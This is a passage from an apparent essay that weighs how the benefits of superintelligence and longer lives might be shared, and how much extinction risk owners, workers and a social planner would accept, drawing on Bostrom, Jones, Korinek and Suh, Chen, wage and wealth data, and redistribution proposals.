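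Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, would therefore shorten the best delay. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries are less able to wait because they have fewer years left than people in rich countries, although the gap is narrower because poor countries have younger populations.

How far the argument goes depends on what makes a life fortunate. Bostrom considers the view that about 70 years make a full human life, so that people lose a great deal by dying earlier and gain little by living longer. On this view the young would have the strongest claims and the best delay would be much longer. He rejects it because much of what makes extra years unattractive today is the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would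 give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

The argument that the poor should want AI sooner depends on their receiving the treatment. Someone with 10 years left and a one-in-ten chance of getting it should accept a 24 percent risk, which is less than the young person who was sure of getting it should accept. Someone with no chance of getting it should accept no risk, however old or ill. Bostrom notes that the leading country might benefit more than others, and that people involved in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", but he puts these questions outside the scope of the paper. Prioritarian weights would count against an early launch if the worst off bore the risk without getting the benefits.

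### Replies to Bostrom

Readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* quickly raised this problem. One asked why we should expect everyone to live longer, when elites might capture the benefits, some countries might be excluded and the technology might spread slowly. The reader supposed that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived longer. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the acceptable risk of extinction would be about one in 78,000. In less extreme cases, the acceptable risk depends heavily on discounting.

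| Share of people who live 1,400 years | Limit, no discounting | Limit, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 97.1% | 44.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 77.3% | 7.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 25.4% | 0.8% |

Without discounting, the average gain can be large almost regardless of how many people are excluded, because a few enormous gains outweigh many deaths. In the middle row, averaging favors accepting a 77 percent chance of killing everyone so that one person in ten can live for 1,400 years.

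Another commenter reached a similar conclusion from a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of extinction could stand more generally for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simple model, it would then also be better to kill 97 percent of people for certain if the other 3 percent then lived for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. The commenter thought Bostrom's gamble was even worse, because the surviving 3 percent could at least have descendants.

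Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97 percent. It was not meant to show that such a risk is "acceptable", and it leaves out distribution and the diminishing value of extra years. He added that choosing victims at random would equalize people's chances but leave very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians care about. His defence of the arithmetic is fair, but he also concedes that a rise in average life expectancy can't settle the matter if only a few people get the extra years.

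Others objected to leaving out future generations. One commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, our ancestors should have staked humanity's survival on remote hopes of immortality. Bostrom said he was working out one part of a larger moral picture, not defending the restriction to existing people as the correct view. The paper says its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

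In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that disclaimer is too convenient, because powerful readers may take the calculations literally. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Consent matters more when the gains are unequal, because the people asked to take the risk may know they won't get the treatment.

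Bostrom's choice of 1,400 years also drew complaints, and he agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" as an illustration. Another weakness is that his model has mortality fall for everyone as soon as the launch succeeds. Bostrom says less advanced AI probably wouldn't reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to spread around the world. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but how fast treatments spread would still depend on money, regulators and health systems.

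### How medical gains have spread

Rich people already live much longer than poor people in the same country. *Global health 2050* reports American figures that Raj Chetty and colleagues published in 2016. Between 2000 and 2014, the richest 1 percent of men outlived the poorest 1 percent by about 15 years, and for women the gap was about 10 years. The gap between rich and poor has since widened in the United States, Britain and Denmark, and narrowed in South Korea and many European countries.

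*The life expectancy gap* (2025) compares life expectancy in Germany's most and least deprived areas. Between 2003–2005 and 2020–2022, the gap grew from 5.7 to 7.2 years for men and from 2.6 to 4.3 years for women. Part of the increase came during the pandemic.

*The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* (2025) follows 9.4 million people aged 40 or over. Life expectancy rose in every income group in every decade from the 1960s, but faster for people with higher incomes. Sweden has public health care and low inequality by world standards, so it is probably a favourable case for sharing such gains equally. These gaps also reflect differences in smoking, work and surroundings, not only access to medicine. Still, the results suggest that medical progress in a rich country benefits most people, though unequally.

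The exclusion is more severe across countries. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Global disparities in regulatory approval of prophylactic vaccines, 2005–2024*, tracked 416 new vaccines. High-income countries granted 2,668 approvals and low-income countries granted nine. The first figure counts each European Union approval once per member state, but correcting for this could not close the gap. The median delay after a vaccine's first approval anywhere was 471 days in low-income countries and 213 in high-income ones. These medians cover only the vaccines that were eventually approved in each group of countries, so they understate the problem. Delays have shortened since 2015.

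New products also take years to reach people in poorer countries after approval. Wang and colleagues cite a median of 5.4 years between a vaccine's first licence and its introduction in countries supported by Gavi, the alliance that helps poor countries pay for vaccines. Mao, Urli Hodges and colleagues (2025), in *Development, launch, and scale-up of health products in low-income and middle-income countries*, followed 59 products, including vaccines, drugs and bed nets. Leaving out COVID-19 products, the median time from first launch in a low- or middle-income country to 20 percent uptake across such countries was 5 years. The median from the original idea to that level of uptake was 17.5 years.

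Most of these products treat or prevent diseases that are common in poor countries, and more than half had the backing of a prominent global organisation. An expensive treatment for ageing might spread more slowly. *Accessibility of Biologic Drugs in Morocco* (2026) found that only 13.7 percent of the biologic medicines approved internationally since 2015 were available in Morocco, a middle-income country. The available ones received a Moroccan price an average of 3.75 years after American approval.

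Delaying the longer life for most people lowers the cutoff much less than excluding them from it. In Jones's model at γ = 2, suppose everyone gets 10 percent growth and a tenth of people get the longer life at once. If the other nine-tenths get it ten years later, about the sum of the two medians above, the cutoff falls from 29.0 percent to 26.0 percent. It falls to 17.1 percent if they wait fifty years and to 8.0 percent if they never get it. At Bostrom's average death rate of 2.5 percent a year, more than a fifth of the people waiting would die within the first ten years. Their deaths lower the cutoff only a little because Jones's planner also counts everyone born later, for whom the treatment would already be available.

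## Will AI's gains go mainly to capital owners?

Most people would pay for longer lives, or anything else AI makes possible, out of their wages, so their gains depend heavily on whether wages rise along with the economy. Economists divide a country's income into a *labour share*, which workers receive as pay and benefits, and a *capital share*, which goes to the owners of firms, machines, land and buildings as profit, interest and rent. The New York Fed's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) puts the American labour share at around 63 percent through the late twentieth century. Because the share hardly moved, average pay rose about as fast as output per worker. Pay could stop keeping pace with output if advanced AI made machines good enough substitutes for people.

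### How easily machines replace people

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. If workers become 1 percent more expensive relative to machines, firms use σ percent more machines per worker. Below 1, workers and machines mostly need each other, as drivers and trucks do. Above 1, they are mostly rivals. In the standard formula with a constant σ, K units of capital, L workers and a weight a on capital,

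capital's income / labour's income = [a/(1−a)] × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Adding machines raises capital's share of income if σ is above 1, because the exponent is then positive. If σ is below 1, adding machines lowers that share, because workers become scarce relative to machines and can command higher wages. Suppose workers start with two-thirds of all income, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold.

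| σ | Output | Labour's share afterwards | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 99.5% | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 67% | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 17% | 4 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 34 times | 2% | unchanged |

At σ = 2, labour's share falls from two-thirds to one-sixth, but wages still quadruple. Wages stand still only in the last row, where a machine can do everything a worker can. No employer there will pay a worker more than it costs to rent the machine. Extra machines raise output without making labour scarcer, and the income from them goes to their owners.

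Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, finds that making capital a better substitute for labour typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income. But a lower share doesn't necessarily mean lower pay, and more machines alone would not make wages fall.

### The race between automation and accumulation

Wages can fall when machines become able to do tasks that only people could do before. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as a range of tasks of different difficulty that are automated one after another, until machines can do all of them and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is reached. Automating a task lowers wages by pushing workers into the remaining tasks, while adding machines raises wages by making the remaining human work more valuable. In *Economic Policy Challenges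 for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes a race between these two effects, in which wages may fall if automation goes too fast, even if it never becomes complete.

A simpler model than theirs shows how the race works. Suppose that people spend the same amount on every task, that machines can do a share β (beta) of the tasks, and that one machine does as much as one worker at any task it can do. Workers then earn a share 1 − β of income. With k machines per worker, the wage is

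w = [k(1−β)/β]^β

This holds until w falls to 1, which is what a machine earns. At that point workers start doing automated tasks alongside the machines, and the wage stays at 1. The table starts with 32 machines per worker, an arbitrary figure, and shows wages relative to the starting wage.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage, if machines per worker stay the same | Wage, with ten times as many machines |
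|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Two-thirds | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| 97% | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| All | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this model, automating the first tasks raises wages because output grows faster than labour's share shrinks. As automation continues, wages collapse before machines can do every task. Having ten times as many machines delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. The collapse doesn't depend on AI companies earning monopoly profits, because the model assumes perfect competition.

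Korinek and Suh find the same pattern in their simulations, which begin with a labour share of 66 percent. Under "business as usual", output grows by about 2 percent a year, and total wages and the return on capital rise roughly together. In their baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before full automation, while the economy moves to steady growth of 18 percent a year. In an aggressive version, full automation takes five years and growth takes off sooner. In a fourth scenario, automation surges before the economy has built enough machines to go with it. Wages also collapse, but start growing again as automation slows and capital catches up.

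These simulations assume a speed of automation, so they provide no evidence about how fast it will be. They also assume that owners can turn income into useful machines without running short of power, land or chips. A shortage of any of these would slow the accumulation of capital, and workers would do worse if automation went ahead anyway.

### Work that stays scarce

The simple model also assumes that people spend the same share of their income on each task however cheap the automated ones become. If people instead spend a larger share on whatever remains scarce, a few tasks that machines can't do could support wages across the whole economy.

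Suppose half of all spending goes on goods that machines will make and half on work that only people can do. Machine-made goods then become a hundred times cheaper relative to human work. If the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the share of spending on machine-made goods falls to 9 percent and the other 91 percent goes to people. If they are close substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, the machine-made share rises to 99 percent. Food is an example of the first case. Machines do most of the work on modern farms, and households in rich countries spend only a small part of their income on food.

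People may keep some jobs, such as repairing old buildings, because the work is difficult for robots, but only until robots improve. They may keep others, such as childcare, live music and religious services, because many customers want a person, though those tastes could change if the machine version became much better or much cheaper.

Even a lasting preference for human work helps workers only if the people with money spend it on that work. If most income goes to a few owners who reinvest nearly all of it in more machines, little of it reaches nurses or musicians. Labour's share of income then depends on how much owners save as well as on what they like to buy.

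### Why higher returns matter

How much workers gain from automation also depends on what happens to the return on capital. When a new technology makes production cheaper and firms compete, the saving has to go to somebody:

fall in costs (%) = capital share × rise in return on capital (%) + labour share × rise in wages (%)

In a growth model with a single long-lived consumer, a rise in the return on capital leads to more saving, which brings the return back to its original level. Workers therefore receive the entire gain in the long run. If automation cuts costs by 3 percent and labour's share is two-thirds, wages rise by 4.5 percent.

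Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, replace the single consumer with a theory of how wealth is distributed across households. Automation then increases inequality by raising the return on wealth at workers' expense. In the example above, a 9 percent rise in the return would offset the whole 3 percent saving and leave wages unchanged. Moll and colleagues conclude that automation is more likely to bring stagnant wages, and therefore stagnant incomes at the bottom, and they estimate that it explains part of the observed rise in income and wealth inequality. Their evidence concerns ordinary automation in recent decades, so it can't show what much more capable AI would do, but the same mechanism would apply.

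In their 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel ask whether the French economist Thomas Piketty will turn out to be right about a future in which robots do the work. Piketty argued that inequality keeps rising unless governments stop it, and most economists thought this was wrong about the past. The usual objection is that as the rich accumulate capital, workers become scarce, so wages rise and the return on capital falls. If machines can fully replace workers, more capital no longer makes workers scarce, and nothing in the labour market stops large fortunes from growing faster than small ones.

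Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose two families both earn 10 percent a year on their wealth. The richer one reinvests four-fifths of its earnings and the poorer one reinvests a fifth, so their wealth grows by 8 and 2 percent a year. After 50 years, a gap of 10 to 1 becomes about 174 to 1.

Trammell and Patel also discuss the "privatization of returns". Fast-growing companies can raise large sums from private investors for years before they sell shares to the public, so ordinary savers and most pension plans get little chance to invest early. Chen's model of AI share prices similarly separates owners of private AI firms from everybody else. If the biggest gains come before AI companies list their shares, figures on listed shares will understate how concentrated those gains are.

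The spiral may not go so far, for several reasons. It requires machines to replace people in almost all work, including work that customers still want a person to do. Large fortunes also break up as heirs divide them, spend them, give them away or invest badly, so a family's saving rate may not last for 50 years. And if land or energy became the scarce input, the return on machines would fall as owners built more of them. But that would help workers only if they owned some of the land or energy. Many own a home, and ordinary households hold a larger share of the country's real estate than of its company stock, but renters would get none of the extra income. The spiral is therefore a plausible result of full automation, but there is much less reason to expect it while important work still needs people.

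### The case that consumers get most of the gain

The strongest evidence against the view that owners take everything is historical. Inventors and their investors have usually kept very little of the value they created, because rivals copied their inventions and drove down prices. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that producers captured about 2.2 percent of the benefits of technological progress between 1948 and 2001, "only a minuscule fraction," and passed the rest on to consumers. It also estimates that innovators capture about 7 percent of the gain at first, and that this share shrinks by roughly a fifth each year.

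*Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, gives an example from the dot-com boom in which internet-related industries make up 5 percent of the economy and their productivity growth jumps from 5 to 15 percent a year. If entrepreneurs kept 90 percent of the benefit, the value of their companies would rise by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept the historical share of 2.2 percent, the rise would be only about $150 billion. Investors were pricing in a share of the benefit that innovators had almost never kept, and many of those stocks collapsed soon afterwards. High prices for AI stocks today are therefore weak evidence that their owners will keep most of AI's benefits.

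AI might be different if a leading system helped build its successor and so kept its owner ahead of rivals for longer. But a more basic problem is that the estimate measures what innovators capture, not what capital owners receive. In the simple model of automated tasks above, innovators capture nothing, consumers pay the lowest possible prices, and labour's share still falls towards zero. Wages in that model are measured in goods, so they already account for cheaper goods. Falling prices benefit a family that lives on investments however little its members could earn by working, but they benefit a family without investments only as long as it has some other income to spend.

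A second argument is that workers can gain even as their share of income falls. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*, accepts for the sake of argument that labour's share of American income has fallen, but questions the usual conclusion that income has moved from workers to owners. If total income rises from 100 to 150 while labour's share falls from 60 to 50 percent, workers' income rises from 60 to 75. ITIF's *the false panic over workers declining share of income*, from a technology policy think tank, criticises politicians for treating the low share as proof of a rigged economy. Wages could rise in this way, but we need data to tell whether they have.

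### What has happened to pay so far

American employees received 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If their share for the full year is also below half, it will be the first such year since the series began in 1929. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) gives the total as GDP, which measures the same economy by adding up spending rather than incomes. Real gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent in the same quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Corporate profits rose by $206 billion, after rising by $384 billion in the second quarter.

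The 49.6 percent figure leaves out the earnings of self-employed people. The main alternative, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), estimates those earnings by assuming that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees. It covers businesses other than farms, about three-quarters of the economy. On this measure, labour's share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026).

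Part of the decline comes from how income is classified. Owners of many law firms, medical practices and consultancies have changed their companies' legal form to save tax, and their pay now counts as profit. Bernstein (2026), in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, cites the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the decline to this reclassification. About two-thirds of the decline remains after accounting for these changes, and Bernstein points out that even the reclassified income goes mostly to top earners.

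The cause of the rest is harder to identify, but the timing counts against AI as the main one. The labour share began its long decline in the early 2000s. New York Fed researchers find that the 1.6-percentage-point fall since the pandemic resembles those after earlier recessions. They also find that it came entirely from declines within industries, not from growth in industries that pay workers a smaller share. This doesn't rule out AI, since automation inside firms would produce the same result. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). S&P Global (2026) instead calls technological change, and AI in particular, a leading contributor to the falling share since the pandemic. Economists it interviewed say that firms are spending on data centres and delaying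 hiring.

Prices explain a good deal of the latest fall. The percentage change in labour's share is the growth in hourly pay minus the growth in productivity and in the prices that firms charge. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay and benefits across all businesses rose by 3.5 percent, productivity by 2.1 percent and firms' prices by 4.7 percent. Together these changes cut labour's share by about 3 percent, or nearly two percentage points. Hourly pay fell slightly after adjusting for consumer prices. If competition had been passing productivity gains on to consumers quickly enough, real pay would have risen. But one year of inflation, which Bernstein links to war, is weak evidence about the long run.

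Between the end of 2019 and mid-2026, hourly wages rose by 3 percent after inflation while profits rose by 50 percent, according to figures from the journalist Greg Ip that Bernstein quotes. Productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year over nearly the same period, or about 14 percent in total. The wage figure is an average, which high earners can pull up, so a typical worker may have gained less. Pay has been close to stagnant for most workers so far, but AI cannot have caused most of that.

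### Who owns the shares

If income moves from wages to capital, who gains depends on who owns the capital. The least wealthy half of American households owned 1.1 percent of company shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The Federal Reserve valued the shares owned by the richest 0.1 percent at $13.3 trillion, 18 percent more than a year earlier.

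The latest comparable figures for the whole of the wealthiest tenth are from the third quarter of 2025, when the top 1 percent held $28.3 trillion in shares and the next 9 percent held $20.9 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's accounts. Remy (2026), in *Federal reserve reveals troubling reality about wealthy Americans*, puts the top tenth's share of the total at more than 87 percent. That means the top 1 percent owned about half of all shares, and the next 40 percent of households below the top tenth owned about 12 percent. Rising share prices affect ordinary savers more than they used to. Shares made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the dot-com boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). But most of the gain still goes to the wealthiest tenth.

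Pensions spread ownership more widely. In a *defined-contribution* plan, workers build up a pot of investments, often shares. The Federal Reserve estimates that the top 0.1 percent own only 1.2 percent of the total in these plans, and the rest of the top 1 percent own 10.6 percent. Together that is about 12 percent, compared with about half of the shares people own outside pension plans. *Defined-benefit* plans promise a fixed income in retirement. The Federal Reserve estimates that the top 1 percent hold even less of these, with 1.6 percent held by the top 0.1 percent and 5.0 percent by the others. But when shares held by a defined-benefit plan rise in value, the gain mostly strengthens the plan and saves the employer money, and the worker's pension stays the same.

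Pensions therefore help mainly people with steady jobs and workplace savings plans. They would protect fewer people if AI removed the jobs, because younger workers would have had little time to save.

### Who gains under each view

Everyone gains if human labor and machines remain complements, if enough work stays scarce, or if capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. Nordhaus's evidence on competition supports this outcome as long as most people still earn wages. Tabarrok's point about shares and levels also fits, since pay would still rise, though more slowly than profits. Of the three outcomes, this one is closest to the one-consumer models, although gains would differ from person to person.

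If the savings from automation go into higher returns on wealth, as Moll and colleagues think likely for workers at the bottom, most people's wages stay about where they are and the extra income goes to owners. If AI raised average consumption tenfold from Jones's figure of $40,000 and the extra went to people in proportion to their shares, the bottom half would gain a little under $8,000 a year each. That is a useful sum, but tiny beside the gain of over $3 million a year for each person in the top tenth. In the ten-person economy with one winner, which is an extreme version of this case, the acceptable risk of extinction fell to a fraction of the usual figure.

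Most people lose if automation outpaces capital accumulation and wages collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. If wages disappeared, the economy grew tenfold, and everyone lived on a share of the total in proportion to their current share of wealth, the average person in the bottom half would have $8,800 a year, less than most of them live on today. People in the next 40 percent would have about $120,000, so quite small differences in wealth would determine how most people fared. The economy would have to grow almost 23-fold before the bottom half could consume $20,000 each, which would take about 33 years at 10 percent annual growth. Homes, pensions and government transfers would soften the fall, while larger stakes in private companies would widen the gap.

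A country could pass through more than one of these patterns. In Korinek and Suh's baseline, wages rise a little before they collapse, so a boom that ends badly for workers could at first look like one that benefits everybody.

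## Would owners and workers accept the same gamble, and can transfers bring them together?

If wages collapse and a few owners take AI's gains, owners and everyone else face different gambles, even though they share the same risk of extinction. The ten-person economy shows how much those gambles can differ at γ = 2. Everyone starts with consumption of 1 (about $40,000 a year), AI raises the total from 10 to 100, and a single owner takes the whole gain.

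The owner's utility rises from 6 to 6.989. An owner who cared only about their own gain and survival would therefore accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 6/6.989, or 14.2 percent. A worker who gains nothing would accept no risk. The planner, who adds up all ten utilities, would accept up to 1.6 percent. At a risk of 1 percent the planner would go ahead, even though nine people in ten would be worse off and would vote against it.

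If AI also cuts the workers' consumption by a quarter, each worker's utility falls by a third of a unit, so the nine lose 3 units in total. The owner can gain at most 1 unit, however rich AI makes them, so the planner refuses the AI even if it carries no extinction risk. With log utility, the workers lose 2.6 units and the owner gains 4.5, so the planner would still accept an extinction risk of up to 3.1 percent.

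### An owner who is already rich

In reality, the people who own AI companies were rich before AI, and at γ = 2 this makes them far more cautious. Someone who consumes c times the average would accept an extinction risk of at most 1/(7c), even in exchange for infinite consumption. That limit is 1.4 percent for an owner who consumes ten times the average, and about one in 7,000 for an owner who consumes a thousand times the average, or $40 million a year.

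Owners can also be more cautious than workers and want to delay AI. If AI multiplied everyone's consumption by ten, an average worker would accept a 13.0 percent risk of extinction, while an owner who consumes ten times the average would accept only 1.3 percent. Log utility narrows the gap, with the worker accepting 27.7 percent and the owner 21.7 percent.

Rich people are nevertheless building AI as fast as they can, possibly for several reasons. Their γ may be lower than 2. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Rich owners may also hope for longer life, which justifies about the same risk however much they already consume, so they might accept the gamble for that even if they would reject it for more money. Competition may matter too, since an owner who expects a rival to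 go ahead gains little safety by stopping.

No survey seems to have asked people with different incomes how large a chance of extinction they would accept in return for AI's benefits. The nearest evidence is about general support for developing AI. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, part of a 2019 report on American opinion, found more support for it among people with family incomes above $100,000 than among those with less than $30,000. That is the opposite of what Jones's formula predicts if everyone gains in proportion, and it fits the view that the rich expect to gain most. But support was also higher among men, graduates and people with programming experience, so income may not be the cause. People can also support developing AI without accepting any particular risk.

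### A household that can block AI

Chen's model of share prices, which includes an ordinary household and owners of private AI firms, can represent such a disagreement. Each year there is a small chance of a sudden leap in AI. If the leap doesn't cause extinction, total consumption rises by a fraction η (eta), and the household's share of it shrinks to a fraction φ (phi, which Chen calls the displacement parameter) of what it was. Both numbers are 0.5 in the main example, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

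The household can buy shares in listed AI companies, whose dividends grow faster than the economy after a leap, but not founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't yet exist. Listed AI shares are therefore its only insurance against a leap, and it pays a high price for them. With a 1 percent yearly chance of a leap and no extinction risk, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. If a fifth of leaps cause extinction, these ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because insurance is worth less to a household that may not survive to collect it.

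Chen then adds a good kind of leap and lets the household block AI development by giving up 1 percent of its consumption forever. In the numerical example, the household starts with 70 percent of total consumption, a leap has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and 5 percent of leaps cause extinction. Of the rest, 70 percent are good, and the household then receives all consumption, a little over twice what it had before. In the other 30 percent, its consumption falls by a quarter. With γ = 10, the household blocks AI even though a good leap is more than twice as likely as a bad one. If it could buy a stake in the private firms, it would be 50 percent richer after either kind of leap and would let AI go ahead.

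The result depends on the household being extremely risk-averse. At γ = 10, the bad leap lowers its utility by about twelve times as much as the good leap raises it. At γ = 2, the good leap raises utility by more than the bad leap lowers it, and the household would welcome the gamble. If it had Jones's utility function and an average income, and faced the same seven-to-three odds, it would accept an extinction risk of about 4.4 percent. The good leap is also odd because it leaves the AI owners with nothing.

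Chen acknowledges that AI agents produced nearly all of the paper. Chen chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. In the preface, Chen warns that the formal proposition behind the veto is incorrect as written and holds only if extinction risk is left out.

The model's utility function has no constant ū, so when γ is above 1 extinction scores better than any life. With γ = 9 instead of 10 in the numerical example, the household blocks AI if no leap causes extinction but lets it go ahead if 5 percent of leaps do, because the risk of death makes the gamble more attractive. This error makes the household less inclined to block AI, so at γ = 10 it would be even keener to do so if the model treated death as a loss. But the model can't give a risk cutoff without a different utility function.

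### What a transfer does to each side

Chen also asks whether a government could make the household willing to accept the gamble by taxing the owners after a leap. In the model, higher taxes are more wasteful, and a tax at rate τ (tau) loses a fraction δτ of its revenue, where δ measures waste and has nothing to do with extinction. Chen's larger leap multiplies total consumption by ten and cuts the household's share to a twentieth of what it was, so without a transfer its consumption halves. With a 30 percent tax and δ = 0.9, the government loses 27 percent of the revenue and the household still ends up with 3.5 times its original consumption. A tax of less than 4 percent would be enough to leave it no worse off. After the smaller leap, with δ = 0.5, the tax needed is about 20 percent.

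Chen calls the waste in this example gross, but 27 percent is well under the 60 percent loss that Arthur Okun was willing to accept. More importantly, the example assumes that the tax doesn't affect the size of the leap or the chance that it happens.

Adding Jones's utility function turns these gains into the highest extinction risk a household would accept. At γ = 2, a household with average consumption that expected to lose half of it would accept no risk. With the 30 percent tax, it would accept a risk of up to about 11 percent.

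Transfers have the same effect in the ten-person economy. The next table shows transfers from the owner, who would otherwise consume 91, shared equally among the nine workers.

| Units taken from the owner | Each worker consumes | Worker's cutoff | Owner's cutoff | Planner's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0% | 14.2% | 1.6% |
| 9 | 2 | 7.7% | 14.1% | 8.4% |
| 27 | 4 | 11.1% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
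| 81 | 10 | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |

Transferring 9 units, a tenth of the gain, from the owner to the workers moves the workers' cutoff more than halfway to the owner's and barely changes the owner's. The owner loses about a thousandth of a unit of utility, while each worker gains half a unit of utility. All ten people would then accept any extinction risk below 7.7 percent.

Waste in the transfers makes little difference at γ = 2. To double the workers' consumption, the government would have to take 18 units if half of every dollar were lost and 45 units if four-fifths were lost, but the planner's cutoff would still be 8.4 percent in both cases. Heavy taxes might do more harm by shrinking the gain itself, as the studies of trade allow for. But even if equal sharing destroyed half of AI's whole gain, everyone would consume 5.5 and accept a 12.0 percent risk. With log utility, the same loss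 would reduce the cutoff for equal shares from 27.7 to 22.1 percent, which is still about three times the 7.0 percent that the planner accepts when one person takes the whole gain.

### What the compensation test permits

The Kaldor-Hicks compensation test requires only that the winners could pay the losers and still gain. Chen's paper applies the test only to leaps that humanity survives, so it counts AI as efficient whenever total consumption rises. An AI that raised consumption by 1 percent would then pass no matter how likely it was to kill everyone.

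A proper test has to include payment for the risk. At γ = 2, a worker who starts with consumption of 1 will accept an extinction risk δ if consumption after a successful launch is at least

c = 1 / (7 − 6/(1 − δ))

| Extinction risk | Each worker must receive, per year | Owner is left with |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,600 | 90.4 |
| 5% | $18,500 | 86.8 |
| 10% | $80,000 | 73 |
| 13% | $347,000 | 13 |

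To accept a 1 percent risk, a worker needs about 6.5 percent more consumption for life, close to the 6 percent that valuing a year of life at six years' consumption would suggest. The owner could compensate all nine workers with less than 1 percent of the owner's consumption. The compensation needed rises steeply with the risk. At a risk of just over 13 percent, each worker needs a consumption of 10, which leaves the owner with 10 as well, only just enough to make the risk worth taking. At higher risks, the owner can't compensate the workers and still gain.

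That limit equals the cutoff for a single average consumer. When people start out equal, the one-consumer model is equivalent to the compensation test, because both depend only on total consumption. Payments could persuade everyone to accept a 13.0 percent risk, but without them nine out of ten people have good reason to refuse it.

The test can also be passed when most of the winners' gain is income that the losers used to earn. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), which models workers who are replaced by AI, helped by it or employed to build it, finds that during the transition output can grow by less than displaced workers lose in wages. If output rises by 10 while displaced workers lose 15, the others gain 25 and could repay the 15 with 10 left over, but three-fifths of their gain was previously the displaced workers' income. To leave nobody worse off, a government in this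 model has to tax both profits and the workers who build AI, because those workers gain most and a tax on capital owners alone would miss them. The right mix of the two taxes changes as AI becomes more productive.

### Payments after the gamble

A factory can compensate the neighbours it has harmed, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so payments made after the launch can reach workers only if humanity survives. The payments in the table are large enough to make up for the chance that they never arrive. But at γ = 2, no payment is large enough if the risk is above one in seven. Paying in advance is also difficult, because before the launch the owner is no richer than anyone else.

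Workers therefore have to rely on a promise, and the owner has less reason to keep it once the AI works. If machines can do all the work, workers can no longer strike, and the owner can afford lawyers, lobbyists and a move to another country. Suppose the owner promises to double everyone's consumption and workers think there is an even chance of getting it. If a broken promise leaves them where they started, the largest extinction risk they should accept falls from 7.7 to 4.0 percent. If a broken promise costs them a quarter of their consumption, it falls to 1.4 percent. In that case, if the chance of being paid is below 40 percent, they should refuse the AI even if it carried no risk of extinction.

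Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main ways to make such payments. They model an economy in which AI software can do all the thinking but needs physical capital, such as chips to run on and robots to act through. As software becomes abundant, capital becomes the bottleneck, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of the hardware. A tax on the use of AI models (a "token tax") could reduce inequality for a while, but the income it could reach would keep shrinking. They conclude that only policies aimed at income from physical capital would have a lasting effect.

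Growiec and colleagues favour two kinds of transfer. A universal basic income would pay everybody a regular sum out of taxes on capital. It would have to rise with capital income, and owners would have an incentive to lobby for slower increases. Universal basic capital would give everyone a share in the capital, which grows with the economy without further legislation. People must not be able to sell these shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. They expect owners to have more reason to evade a tax than to resist shared ownership, though they call this speculative. Shares that people already hold before a launch also seem more secure than a promised future tax, although a later government could take them away.

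The survey assumes throughout that humanity has avoided extinction, so it doesn't address how much risk any of these policies would make acceptable. It also measures inequality by the spread of incomes, whereas a risk cutoff at γ = 2 depends mostly on how much the poorest people consume.

### Proposals for sharing AI wealth

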